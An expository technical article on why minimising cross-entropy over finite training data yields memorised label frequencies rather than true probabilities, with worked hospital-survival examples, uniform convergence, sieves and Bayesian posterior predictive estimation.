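# Why minimising cross-entropy on finite data does not recover the true probabilities

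## What does minimising cross-entropy promise?

Cross-entropy measures how badly predicted probabilities fit the outcomes that occur. It is the standard training loss for neural networks that choose among categories, including image classifiers, diagnostic models and language models (where the categories are the possible next words or word fragments). The usual justification is a theorem that cross-entropy, averaged over the whole process that generates the data, is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. But training uses a finite list of examples, and the predictions with the lowest cross-entropy on that list can be very far from the true probabilities.

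*Deep Probability Estimation* (Liu, Kaku and colleagues, 2022) studies how to predict, from a microscope image x of a patient's tumour, whether the patient will be alive in five years. The label y is 1 for patients who survived five years after the image and 0 for the rest. A photograph of a cat usually determines its label, but survival also depends on other illnesses and much else that the tumour image doesn't show, so two patients with identical images can have different outcomes. The useful prediction is therefore a probability. If 70% of all patients with a given image survive, the true conditional probability p(y=1|x) is 0.7. Hospital records show only whether each patient survived, not this probability. The randomness that remains in y when x is known is called label noise.

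### From scores to a loss

A classifier computes one unbounded score for each class k, the logit z_k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that are positive and sum to one:

q(k|x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With two classes, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the difference between the two logits. The cross-entropy loss on one example is −log q(y|x), the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label that occurred. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 if the model gave that label a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 if it gave 0.1.

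There are two ways to average this loss, and the difference between them matters more than anything else in the subject. The population loss is the expected value over fresh data from the true process:

L(q) = E[−log q(y|x)], with (x, y) drawn from p

The empirical loss is the average over the n examples in the training set:

L_n(q) = (1/n) Σ_i −log q(y_i|x_i)

Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, call these the risk and the empirical risk, and note that in practice we have only samples from the data distribution. Training therefore uses the empirical loss, L_n. Gradient descent computes the slope of L_n with respect to the model's parameters θ, takes a small step downhill, θ ← θ − η∇L_n(θ), and repeats. Each step commonly uses a small batch of examples instead of all n. One full pass through the training set is an epoch.

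### The decomposition

For a single input x, the expected loss is −Σ_y p(y|x) log q(y|x). Adding and subtracting Σ_y p(y|x) log p(y|x) splits it in two:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the label at this x. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the true one. Averaging over inputs gives

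L(q) = H(y|x) + E_x[KL(p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x))]

where H(y|x) is the conditional entropy of y given x. The model q does not appear in H(y|x), so training can only affect the divergence. And the divergence is never negative. Since log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1,

−KL = Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0

with the sums running over labels that have positive probability. Equality holds only if q = p for every label. The population loss therefore has one minimiser, p(y|x), apart from inputs that occur with probability zero, where the loss puts no constraint on the model.

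For the tumour image with p = 0.7, the expected loss of a prediction q is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). Its derivative is zero at q = 0.7, where the expected loss is 0.611, all of it entropy. A prediction of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.765, and a prediction of 0.5 has 0.693. Although each label is 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.7 because the expected loss averages over many patients with the same image.

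*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) observes that we do not generally know the entropy of the true process, so we cannot use the decomposition to work out how much of a given loss a better model could remove. A test loss of 0.611 might come from a perfect model of a noisy disease or from a poor model of a nearly deterministic one.

The true distribution minimises other expected scores besides cross-entropy. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true distribution. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to Good in 1952 and the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. The squared-error score that Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950 is also strictly proper, with squared distance in place of KL divergence. A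 score that rewards the forecaster with the probability given to the outcome is not proper. At p = 0.7 the expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is largest at q = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. Counting correct classifications is proper but not strictly so, because every forecast above one half gets the same expected score here. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so a flaw in the scoring rule of either kind can't explain why a trained network predicts a noisy label with certainty.

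### What the proof needs

The proof requires three conditions: the expectation must be over the true distribution, some setting of the model's parameters must produce p(y|x), and the optimiser must reach the global minimum. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) states the last two as a formal assumption about the population loss before equating the trained classifier's outputs with the true probabilities.

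"True distribution" here means the process behind the training data, which may differ from the process behind the data the model is used on. Duarte and colleagues give the example of a detector in which real signals are rare, but the training set is half signal and half background. Similarly, suppose the hospital trained on equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors, and the minimiser gave some image a 0.7 probability of survival. In a population where only one patient in ten survives, and where images look the same within each outcome as before, Bayes' rule lowers that probability to about 0.21. Making this correction requires knowing the class proportions in both the training data and the new population.

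Model classes that are too narrow also cause problems. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can affect even plain logistic regression. For large networks, though, narrowness is seldom the main concern. Even when the other two conditions are granted, training in practice replaces the expectation over the true distribution with an average over n examples.

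Minimising cross-entropy on a finite sample can still give estimates close to the true probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery describe how, when a parametric model is fitted by optimising the average of a strictly proper score, the estimate tends to the true parameter as n grows. A logistic regression with three coefficients, fitted to a million patients, should come close if its form is right. However, the argument is asymptotic and assumes that the model stays fixed as the data grow. A network with enough parameters to fit every label separately can push the empirical loss below that of p(y|x) by putting all its probability on the labels that occurred.

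Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that isolates the effect of finite data. They took photographs of faces, assigned each a probability of disease based on the person's age, and drew the labels at random from those probabilities. When they redrew the labels at every epoch, which imitates an unlimited supply of outcomes, networks trained on cross-entropy were well calibrated. When they drew the labels once and kept them, the predicted probabilities eventually collapsed to 0 or 1, even though the loss function was the same.

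### Three things called "posterior"

Accounts of this theorem commonly state that a network learns "the Bayesian posterior". The phrase is ambiguous, and the ambiguity is not harmless.

In the theorem above, p(y|x) is called the posterior because Bayes' rule gives it from the class frequencies and the distribution of inputs within each class: p(y|x) = p(x|y)p(y)/p(x). It is a property of the patients and images, and does not depend on any training set.

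A Bayesian statistician more often means a distribution over hypotheses. Let θ index the possible data-generating processes, let π(θ) be a prior over them, and let D be the observed data. The posterior over parameters is then

p(θ|D) ∝ π(θ) Π_i p(y_i|x_i, θ)

The posterior predictive distribution is a prediction about a new label, obtained by averaging over the hypotheses with these weights:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

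An example shows the difference between the true probability, the posterior over hypotheses and the posterior predictive probability. A drawer holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. The first kind lands heads with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it once and gets heads. The true probability of heads for this coin is still 1/4 or 3/4, depending on its kind. The posterior over hypotheses puts weight 3/4 on the second kind. The posterior predictive probability of another head is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8, which doesn't match the true probability for either kind.

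Minimising cross-entropy does lead to the posterior predictive when a network is trained across many tasks, each with its own θ drawn from the prior, and the input includes a short list c of labelled examples from the task. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) proves that the minimiser of the population loss is then the posterior predictive given c. This is the same theorem applied to a larger input, x together with c, because the true conditional probability of y given both, across the whole population of tasks, is the posterior predictive. A network trained on endless draws from the drawer, with one toss as input and the next toss as label, would learn to output 5/8 after a head. A classifier trained on one hospital's records has only one task and one dataset, and the theorem does not imply that its output is the posterior predictive for that dataset.

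### Calibration is a weaker property

Since p(y|x) is never recorded, researchers usually test calibration instead. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, the event should happen for 70% of the inputs to which the model assigns 0.7. Researchers can check this with outcomes alone, by sorting predictions into bins and counting how often the event happens in each.

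The true conditional probabilities are calibrated, but a calibrated model does not necessarily output the true probabilities. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of equal size, one with a true probability of 1/4 and the other of 3/4. A model that outputs 1/2 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, because half of the people do have the event, but its probability is wrong for every person. Accuracy is little help as a check here, because even a model with the exact probabilities classifies only 75% of cases correctly.

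The population cross-entropy is 0.693 for the constant model and 0.562 for the true probabilities. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) uses a decomposition of the loss into calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. Grouping loss comes from giving the same score to inputs whose true probabilities differ. In the two-group case, the constant model has zero calibration loss and a grouping loss of 0.131, and the remaining 0.562 is entropy. The paper gives a similar medical example, in which a classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a set of people and 60% of them have cancer, but the set may consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20% do.

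They also show that a classifier can be calibrated and as accurate as possible without recovering the true probabilities, since its score can be on the correct side of the decision threshold for every input and still be wrong everywhere. They attribute part of the confusion to vocabulary, because some authors use "posterior probabilities" for whatever scores a classifier produces. A bad calibration result shows that a network has not recovered p(y|x), but a good one is evidence only that the network has avoided one kind of error.

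### The results of about 1990

The theorem entered neural network research well before deep learning. Duda and Hart had proved a version for squared error and two classes by 1973, and several papers extended it around 1990. In *Equivalence Proofs for Multi-Layer Perceptron Classifiers and the Bayesian Discriminant Function*, Hampshire and Pearlmutter (1990) proved it for a broad family of losses, including cross-entropy, given networks of sufficient capacity and "asymptotically large" sets of independent examples.

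Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, gave short proofs for squared error and cross-entropy and then tested the claim by simulation. They argued, against a common view at the time, that an intermediate output may simply reflect classes that overlap. Engineers often treated outputs as yes-or-no values and took anything not near 0 or 1 as a sign that the network needed more training. An engineer who thought this way would have kept training the tumour model until its output of 0.7 moved close to 0 or 1.

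They acknowledged that their proofs assume infinite training data and a sufficiently complex network, whereas real training minimises a finite sum by a heuristic search. Their simulations used a single input variable and known probabilities. With 4,000 examples per class, a network with 24 hidden units estimated the true probabilities well where data were dense and less well where they were sparse. Accuracy fell when they cut the data to 3,000 and then 1,000 examples per class, and also when they cut the hidden units to 12 and then 4. Squared error and cross-entropy did about equally well.

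In the 4,000-example runs, the multilayer network trained on each example only once. When every step uses a new example, the steps go down the population loss in expectation, so these runs stayed close to the conditions of the theorem. They are good evidence that the theorem describes real training under those conditions, but they provide little evidence about a network that trains on the same noisy labels a hundred times.

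Xie (2025), in *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network*, restates the claim for modern softmax networks and keeps the old caveats about complexity and sufficient data. With two Gaussian classes of equal width, the network's output nearly matched the true curve after 100 small batches. With classes of unequal width and centres further apart than in an intermediate example, the output still deviated markedly after 10,000 batches in a region where few examples fall. The derivation approximates the expectation by the average over N training examples. Xie's summary then calls minimising this average, the maximum-likelihood objective, "equivalent" to minimising the divergence from the true posterior. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025), a teaching text, blurs the same distinction by calling the minimiser of expected cross-entropy the "true (or empirical) probability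 distribution". For a patient whose image appears once in the records, the true probability may be 0.7, while the empirical one is 0 or 1.

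## What minimises the loss on a finite dataset?

The decomposition of the population loss needs only one fact about p, that it is a probability distribution. A training set defines a probability distribution too, so the same algebra works for the empirical loss. Let n(x) be the number of training examples with input x, and n(x, y) the number with input x and label y. The empirical distribution gives x the probability p̂(x) = n(x)/n and, at that x, gives label y the probability p̂(y|x) = n(x, y)/n(x). Grouping the terms of the empirical loss by input,

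L_n(q) = −Σ_x p̂(x) Σ_y p̂(y|x) log q(y|x)

and adding and subtracting Σ p̂ log p̂ splits it as before:

L_n(q) = H_n + Σ_x p̂(x) KL(p̂(·|x) ‖ q(·|x))

H_n, the entropy of the observed labels given the inputs, depends only on the data, so the loss is lowest when q(y|x) equals the observed label frequencies p̂(y|x) at every training input. The true probabilities p(y|x) do not appear in the formula.

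If ten patients have identical tumour images and six of them survive, the minimiser outputs a survival probability of 0.6 for that image, even if the true probability is 0.7. If an image occurs only once, the minimiser puts all its probability on the recorded label. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, derives this second case and equates overfitting with having no uncertainty at the training inputs.

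Microscope images almost never recur pixel for pixel, so a medical classifier is nearly always in the second case. In text, some inputs recur and others don't. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) applies the decomposition to language models, where x is the preceding text (the context) and y is the next token, a word or word fragment. A context such as "She is excellent at her role as a" can occur many times in a large corpus, sometimes followed by "doctor" and sometimes by "lawyer", and the minimiser reproduces the frequency of each.

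A small transformer can get close to this minimum. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, trained a four-layer transformer on simplified children's stories. The training set had a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 3,050 contexts, about 400 of them distinct, so each distinct context occurred between seven and eight times on average. Training brought the loss to within about 0.0001 of H_n.

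The true probabilities cannot have a lower training loss than the minimiser. Setting q = p in the decomposition gives L_n(p) − H_n = Σ_x p̂(x) KL(p̂(·|x) ‖ p(·|x)), which is positive unless the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities at every input in the dataset.

### Models without labels

An unconditional model assigns probabilities to whole sentences or images instead of predicting a label. Its empirical loss is −(1/n) Σ_i log q(x_i), which is minimised by the empirical distribution, by the same argument. If the n samples are all different, each gets a probability of 1/n and the loss is log n. Everything outside the training set gets zero, because the probabilities must sum to one, so giving any to anything else would take it from the training samples, which would raise the loss.

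With continuous data, q is a density and the loss has no lower bound. A model can place a narrow spike on each sample, and in one dimension, halving the width of every spike doubles the density there and lowers the loss by 0.693. As the spikes narrow, the model approaches the empirical distribution. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that the cross-entropy of the empirical distribution is infinite when the true distribution has a density, because a fresh draw has zero probability of landing exactly on an old sample.

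### What the minimum leaves open

The empirical loss depends on q only at the training inputs. For a new patient's image, the model could output 0.7 or 0.001, and L_n would be the same. So the empirical loss has many minimisers, which agree on the training set and can differ everywhere else.

In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) give an example with no label noise. A learner tastes some papayas and has to predict from softness and colour whether others will be tasty. Papayas are tasty if they fall inside a certain square of the softness-colour plane, and not otherwise. The square covers half of the area in which papayas occur. One predictor returns the recorded label for any papaya in the sample and "not tasty" for all others. It makes no errors on the sample but is wrong about half of all new papayas. A polynomial with a threshold can represent this predictor,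 even though it looks contrived.

No learning algorithm can fill this gap from the data alone. The no-free-lunch theorem, which they prove in the same book, says that for any algorithm whose training set is smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a noiseless labelling on which it has at least a one in seven chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more. The proof restricts the inputs to a set twice the size of the training set. The training set contains at most half of these inputs, and the rest could have any labels. Averaged over all labellings, the algorithm gets half of the unseen inputs wrong. If a network does well on new inputs, something other than the empirical loss must favour the right continuation, such as the architecture or the way gradient descent moves through the parameters.

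The model also cannot match the observed label frequencies exactly at every training input. For the image with six survivors in ten, a logit of log(6/4) = 0.405 gives exactly 0.6. But for an image that occurs once, with label 1, the loss at logit z is log(1 + exp(−z)), which is about 0.01 at z = 4.6, about 0.001 at z = 6.9, and above zero for every finite z. Because the softmax never outputs exactly 0 or 1, finite parameters can bring the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum but never reach it.

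The same happens whenever some label never occurs with some input, which is practically always the case in language. Thrampoulidis works out when a model can at least approach the limit if training changes only the last linear layer. One condition is that some weights reproduce the relative frequencies of the tokens observed after each context. The other is that some direction in weight space raises the logit of every observed token above that of every unobserved one by at least 1, without changing the differences between the observed tokens' logits. Moving a distance γ in that direction pushes the probability of each unobserved token below exp(−γ). Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the loss by enlarging the logits for as long as it runs.

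### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, each with a different image, and the true probability of survival is 0.8 for each patient. About 800 labels are 1 and about 200 are 0. The true probabilities have an average loss of about −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 = 0.500 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). The memoriser, which gives each patient's recorded outcome a probability approaching 1, has a loss approaching 0.

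We can test what the memoriser has learned by drawing a second outcome for each of the same patients. The two outcomes are both 1 with probability 0.64 and both 0 with probability 0.04, so the memoriser, which predicts the first outcome, is right about the second 68% of the time. A rule that always predicts survival is right 80% of the time. If the memoriser gives the recorded label a probability c, its expected loss on the second outcomes is −0.68 log c − 0.32 log(1 − c).

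| Prediction | Loss on recorded labels | Expected loss on fresh labels |
|---|---|---|
| True probability, 0.8 for everyone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Recorded label at 0.68 | 0.386 | 0.627 |
| Recorded label at 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.48 |
| Recorded label at 0.999 | 0.001 | 2.21 |
| Recorded label, limit of certainty | 0 | infinite |

The predictions rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Each extra nine in the confidence lowers the loss on the recorded labels by almost nothing but raises the loss on the fresh ones by about 0.74 nats, so the fresh-label loss can grow without limit. *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification* (2021) similarly notes that, for estimators in general, the risk can be infinite if an estimate is zero where the true probability is positive.

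These losses come from patients the model trained on, so the model's freedom at new inputs does not contribute to them. The harm comes entirely from treating one noisy outcome as the whole distribution. Lowering the model's confidence does not fix this. The best fixed confidence is 0.68, which matches the memoriser's accuracy, and the loss is still 0.627. The model then predicts a survival probability of 0.68 for patients with a recorded survival and 0.32 for the others, when the correct probability is 0.8 for both.

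The records contain enough information to estimate the true survival probability of 0.8 accurately. If a model must give every patient the same probability, its empirical loss is lowest at the overall survival rate, which has a standard error of 0.013 for 1,000 patients. But that loss is about 0.500, which is higher than the memoriser's, so minimising empirical loss over both models selects the memoriser.

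*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) describes the same tradeoff in terms of information. It splits the expected training loss, summed over the dataset, into four terms. Three are never negative: the entropy of the labels under the true process, the information about that process that the weights don't capture, and a divergence between the model's predictions and the best ones possible given the weights. The fourth, which is subtracted, is the information the weights contain about the training labels beyond what the true process determines.

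In the hospital example, the first term is 1,000 × 0.500 = 500 nats. A perfect memoriser has to store all 500 nats (about 720 bits) of this randomness in its weights, and the fourth term then cancels the first exactly. Achille and Soatto point out that the information needed to overfit grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the information needed to describe the true process stays below a fixed limit. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023), which treats the same decomposition, concludes that minimising the empirical cross-entropy leads to memorisation when the labels are noisy. Large networks have enough capacity to do this. In experiments reported by Achille and Soatto, the image classifier AlexNet reached high training accuracy on pictures with completely random labels.

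### Why the law of large numbers does not help

For a predictor chosen before seeing the data, the empirical loss L_n is an average of n independent terms, so by the law of large numbers it approaches the expected loss L as n grows. Predicting 0.8 for everyone, for example, gives an average loss on 1,000 patients that is typically within 0.02 of its expected value, 0.500. The law also applies to a memoriser's table if the table is fixed before seeing the outcomes used to evaluate it. A table made from the first set of outcomes at confidence 0.99 has a loss on the second set near its expected value, 1.48. The law does not guarantee that L_n and L have nearly the same minimiser when n is large, because the minimiser of L_n is chosen using the same data that L_n is computed on.

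The minimiser, however, depends on the same labels that measure its loss. Take 100 patients with different images, and consider every table that assigns each of them a 0 or a 1. There are 2^100 such tables. Any particular one matches all the outcomes with a probability of at most 0.8^100, or about two in ten billion. Yet one of the tables always matches, whatever the outcomes are, and minimising the empirical loss selects it. (Aitchison argues that a single pass through the data escapes this, because the parameters do not yet depend on the example that comes next.)

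Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, begin from this distinction. Bernoulli's theorem, the earliest law of large numbers, covers the frequency of one event. They ask when the frequencies of a whole class of events all come close to their probabilities together, on one sample. For losses, the corresponding requirement on a class Q of predictors is that, for every ε > 0,

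P( sup_{q∈Q} |L_n(q) − L(q)| > ε ) → 0 as n → ∞

where the supremum is the largest gap anywhere in the class. This is uniform convergence.

Their examples of a class that is too rich include the collection of all open sets on the interval from 0 to 1. Tiny open intervals with a total length of 0.001 can cover every point in any finite sample from a uniform distribution. Like the memoriser, the union of these intervals is fitted to the sample. It contains every sampled point, so its frequency is 1, but its probability is at most 0.001. More data do not help, because shorter intervals can cover a larger sample with the same total length.

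Their test counts how many different subsets of a sample the class can pick out. Open sets can pick out all 2^r subsets of r points. Rays of the form x ≤ a can pick out only r + 1, since moving a to the right adds the points one at a time. They proved that the maximum count for any class is either 2^r for every r or at most r^n + 1 for some fixed n. Polynomial growth guarantees uniform convergence for every distribution, because the chance of a large gap for any one event falls exponentially with the sample size. For a given distribution, uniform convergence holds exactly when the expected logarithm of the count, divided by the sample size, goes to zero. Vapnik and Červonenkis (1981; the second name is transliterated differently) later found conditions for averages in general, including average losses, in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the uniform convergence of empirical means*.

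Uniform convergence is useful because it transfers the minimum from one loss to the other. Suppose the gap is at most ε/2 for every predictor in the class. Let q̂ minimise L_n within the class and let q* minimise L. Then, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show,

L(q̂) ≤ L_n(q̂) + ε/2 ≤ L_n(q*) + ε/2 ≤ L(q*) + ε

The middle step holds by the definition of q̂, and the outer steps use the small gap. The first step fails for the memoriser, because L_n(q̂) is near zero while L(q̂) is enormous. When the class contains p, the chain also limits the error in the probabilities. The excess loss L(q̂) − L(p) is the average KL divergence. With two labels, the divergence at each input is at least 2(p − q̂)², so an excess of 0.005 nats means a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05.

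Failure of uniform convergence removes a guarantee but does not prove that a trained network is wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability in binary classification but not in more general learning problems. A training algorithm may also avoid the worst models in its class. But the worked example shows, without any general theory, that the exact minimiser does not recover the true probabilities when each input appears once with a noisy label.

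### Small classes, repeated inputs and sieves

An estimator is consistent if it approaches the truth as n grows. The simplest way to make the empirical minimiser consistent is to fix a small class that contains p. For a finite class of size |Q|, with losses confined to a range of width B, *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a sufficient number of examples for the minimiser to come within ε of the best member with probability 1 − δ:

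n ≥ 2B² log(2|Q|/δ) / ε²

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so this formula applies only if the predicted probabilities are kept away from 0 and 1. If they stay between 0.01 and 0.99, B is about 4.6. With 1,000 candidate predictors, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 45,000 examples are enough. This number is conservative because the bound must hold for every possible distribution, but it grows only with the logarithm of the class size. A model with a few continuous parameters, such as the logistic regression with three coefficients, behaves similarly under suitable bounds. It cannot set each patient's probability independently, because the same three coefficients are fitted to thousands of outcomes. If the class does not contain p, the estimate approaches the member with the smallest average KL divergence from p, and more data will not close the remaining gap.

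For the memoriser's tables, the logarithm no longer keeps the required number of examples small. If a table gives label 1 a probability of either 0.01 or 0.99 at each of K inputs, there are 2^K possible tables, and log 2^K grows in proportion to K. The formula then requires about 2,900 examples per input. When every new example brings a new input, K grows as fast as n, so the condition is never met.

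If K stays fixed while n grows, the inputs recur and even an unrestricted table becomes consistent, because the law of large numbers applies at each input separately. When the true probability is 0.8, the average training loss of the true probabilities exceeds the minimum by 0.500 nats if each input occurs once, by about 0.057 if it occurs ten times, and by about 0.005 if it occurs a hundred times. With ten occurrences, all the labels still agree about 11% of the time, and the minimiser then assigns that label probability 1. With a hundred, this practically never happens, and the observed frequency has a standard error of 0.04.

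In most problems, we have neither a small class known to contain the truth nor a hundred copies of each input. The classical remedy is Ulf Grenander's method of sieves. In *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation by the Method of Sieves*, Geman and Hwang (1982) apply it to problems such as density estimation, where the set of all positive functions with area one is too big for maximum likelihood. The method maximises the likelihood (equivalently, minimises the empirical cross-entropy) over a restricted set, and relaxes the restriction as the sample grows.

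A sieve for the survival problem could use the patient's age. Suppose the true probability falls steadily from 0.9 at the youngest age to 0.3 at the oldest, with patients spread evenly between. If the model assigns one probability to each of k equal age bins, the empirical minimiser is the survival rate within each bin. With 1,000 patients and 10 bins, each bin holds about 100 outcomes, so the standard error is at most 0.05, and the true probability varies by 0.06 across a bin. With a million patients and 100 bins, the standard error is at most 0.005 and the variation is 0.006. Both errors go to zero because the number of bins grows, but only as the cube root of n. If the number of bins stayed at 10, the variation within bins would never shrink. If it grew faster than n, most patients would end up alone in a bin and the model would memorise their outcomes.

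The same idea can work for neural networks. *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification* studies how fast the learned probabilities approach the true ones when a network minimises cross-entropy under a sparsity constraint, which limits how many of its parameters can be nonzero. An overparameterised network trained without this kind of constraint is like a histogram with more bins than patients.

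## What would the Bayes-optimal prediction from finite data be?

No method can recover p(y|x) exactly from a finite dataset, because different processes can produce the same records. If eight of ten patients with identical images survive, the true probability could plausibly be 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. A fairer benchmark for the empirical minimiser is therefore the best prediction the data allow. To define that prediction, we have to state how plausible each possible process was before we saw the data.

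### Minimising the loss we expect

Let θ again index the possible processes, and let L(q; θ) be the population loss of a predictor q when the process is θ. We don't know θ, so we can't minimise L(q; θ) itself. But a prior and the data D give a posterior p(θ|D), and we can minimise the population loss averaged over that posterior:

∫ p(θ|D) L(q; θ) dθ = −E_x Σ_y [∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ] log q(y|x)

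This assumes that inputs have the same distribution under every hypothesis. The expression in square brackets is the posterior predictive distribution p(y|x, D), which does not depend on q. The averaged loss is therefore the cross-entropy of q against p(y|x, D). The decomposition of the population loss applies with p(y|x, D) in place of p(y|x), so the minimiser is q(y|x) = p(y|x, D). Aitchison, who gives this derivation, warns that it does not justify Bayesian inference, since it starts by averaging over a posterior.

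The loss that remains at the minimum has two parts:

H[p(y|x, D)] = ∫ p(θ|D) H[p(y|x, θ)] dθ + ∫ p(θ|D) KL(p(y|x, θ) ‖ p(y|x, D)) dθ

The first integral is the average label noise, which more data cannot remove. The second is the extra loss from not knowing θ, and it shrinks as the data narrow the posterior. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2019) uses the standard terms, calling noise aleatoric uncertainty and doubt about which hypothesis is correct epistemic uncertainty.

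The simplest case is a single image with an unknown survival probability θ. Suppose every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at first. If s of n patients with this image survive, the posterior density is proportional to θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s), which is a Beta distribution, and its mean is the predictive probability of another survival:

p(y=1|D) = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

After one patient who survived, the Bayesian prediction is 2/3, while maximum likelihood gives 1. Averaged over the posterior, the expected loss is 0.637 for a prediction of 2/3, 1.54 for 0.99 and infinite for 1. After eight survivors in ten patients, the Bayesian prediction is 0.75 and the maximum-likelihood estimate is 0.8, with expected losses of 0.562 and 0.570. After 80 in 100, the expected losses differ by about 0.0001. Using the Bayesian prediction instead of maximum likelihood matters most for images that occur once,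 which is the usual case for a medical classifier.

The Bayesian prediction is best on average over the posterior, but not for every θ. If the true probability is 0.8 and eight in ten survive, maximum likelihood gives exactly the right answer and the Bayesian formula gives a slightly wrong one. The prediction also depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior, gives 0.75 after a single survivor.

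### Learning from other patients

In the hospital example, 1,000 patients had different images and the same true survival probability of 0.8. Suppose the prior gives each image its own survival probability θ, drawn independently from the uniform distribution. One patient's outcome then gives no information about another's, so the posterior predictive probability of survival is 2/3 for each recorded survivor, 1/3 for each recorded patient who died and 1/2 for any new patient. On a second set of outcomes for the same patients, the expected loss is 0.627, which matches that of the memoriser at its best fixed confidence to three decimals. For new patients it is 0.693, no better than chance. The Bayesian inference is correct, and these losses result from the choice of prior.

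If the prior instead gives all patients the same θ, the prediction after observing 800 survivors is 801/1002, or 0.799, for everyone, including new patients. Its expected loss is about 0.500, the same as for the true probabilities.

The prior can include both descriptions, with half the weight on a shared θ and half on independent ones. Under the shared θ, the probability of the recorded list of labels is ∫ θ^800 (1 − θ)^200 dθ, or about e^(−504). Under independent ones it is (1/2)^1000, or about e^(−693), because that hypothesis spreads its probability evenly over all 2^1000 possible lists. The posterior therefore favours the shared θ by about 10^82 to one. Minimising the empirical loss selected the memoriser because it scores each description by its best fit to the observed labels, whereas the Bayesian calculation uses the average fit over the prior.

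For real images, we need a prior between these extremes, one that gives similar images similar probabilities. A Gaussian process is one such prior. It makes the function's values at any set of inputs jointly Gaussian, usually with a correlation that falls as the inputs move apart. Wilson writes that a vague prior placed directly on functions would be "disastrous", because it would amount to white noise, in which the value at one input gives no information about the values at nearby inputs. A vague prior on the weights of a convolutional network avoids this because the architecture makes the outputs for different images dependent on each other.

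### Why the most probable setting is not enough

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation picks the single parameter setting with the highest posterior density. Training with weight decay is MAP estimation with a Gaussian prior on the weights. MAP uses a prior and Bayes' rule, but Wilson calls it "not at all Bayesian" because it relies on only one hypothesis.

With a uniform prior and one survivor, the posterior density is 2θ, which peaks at θ = 1. The uniform prior doesn't move the peak, so the MAP prediction is 1, the same as maximum likelihood gives. The posterior mean is 2/3 because it also averages over the lower values of θ that could have produced one survivor.

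The MAP answer also depends on the coordinates. If we describe the same beliefs in terms of the logit z = log(θ/(1 − θ)), the uniform prior on θ has density θ(1 − θ) with respect to z. With the same data, the posterior density then peaks at θ = 2/3 instead of θ = 1. The predictive average is 2/3 in both coordinates.

The logit version agrees with the average because of a peculiarity of Beta distributions. In the drawer of coins, the most probable kind after one head has a 3/4 chance of another head, while the average over both kinds is 5/8, and no change of coordinates removes this difference. The gap between MAP and the average closes when the data leave only one plausible hypothesis. Wilson argues that neural networks are usually far from this point, because many weight settings fit the same data but make different predictions on other inputs.

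### Sampling the posterior of a neural network

A Bayesian neural network puts a prior on the weights, usually an independent Gaussian for each, and averages the predictions of all weight settings, weighted by their posterior probability. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of realistic size, so researchers sample weights from an approximate posterior and average the sampled networks' predictions.

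When Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, did this, the average predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. They used a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and a text classifier on IMDB film reviews. They also sampled from altered posteriors with a temperature T:

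p_T(θ|D) ∝ [p(D|θ) π(θ)]^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is the Bayesian posterior. A "cold" posterior, with T below 1, is sharper, as if each example had occurred 1/T times. At T = 0 only the MAP settings remain. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and test loss were much better once T fell below 1/10, and even at T = 0.0001 the average did better than both the Bayesian posterior and the single network. On the reviews, the best temperatures were roughly between 0.01 and 0.2.

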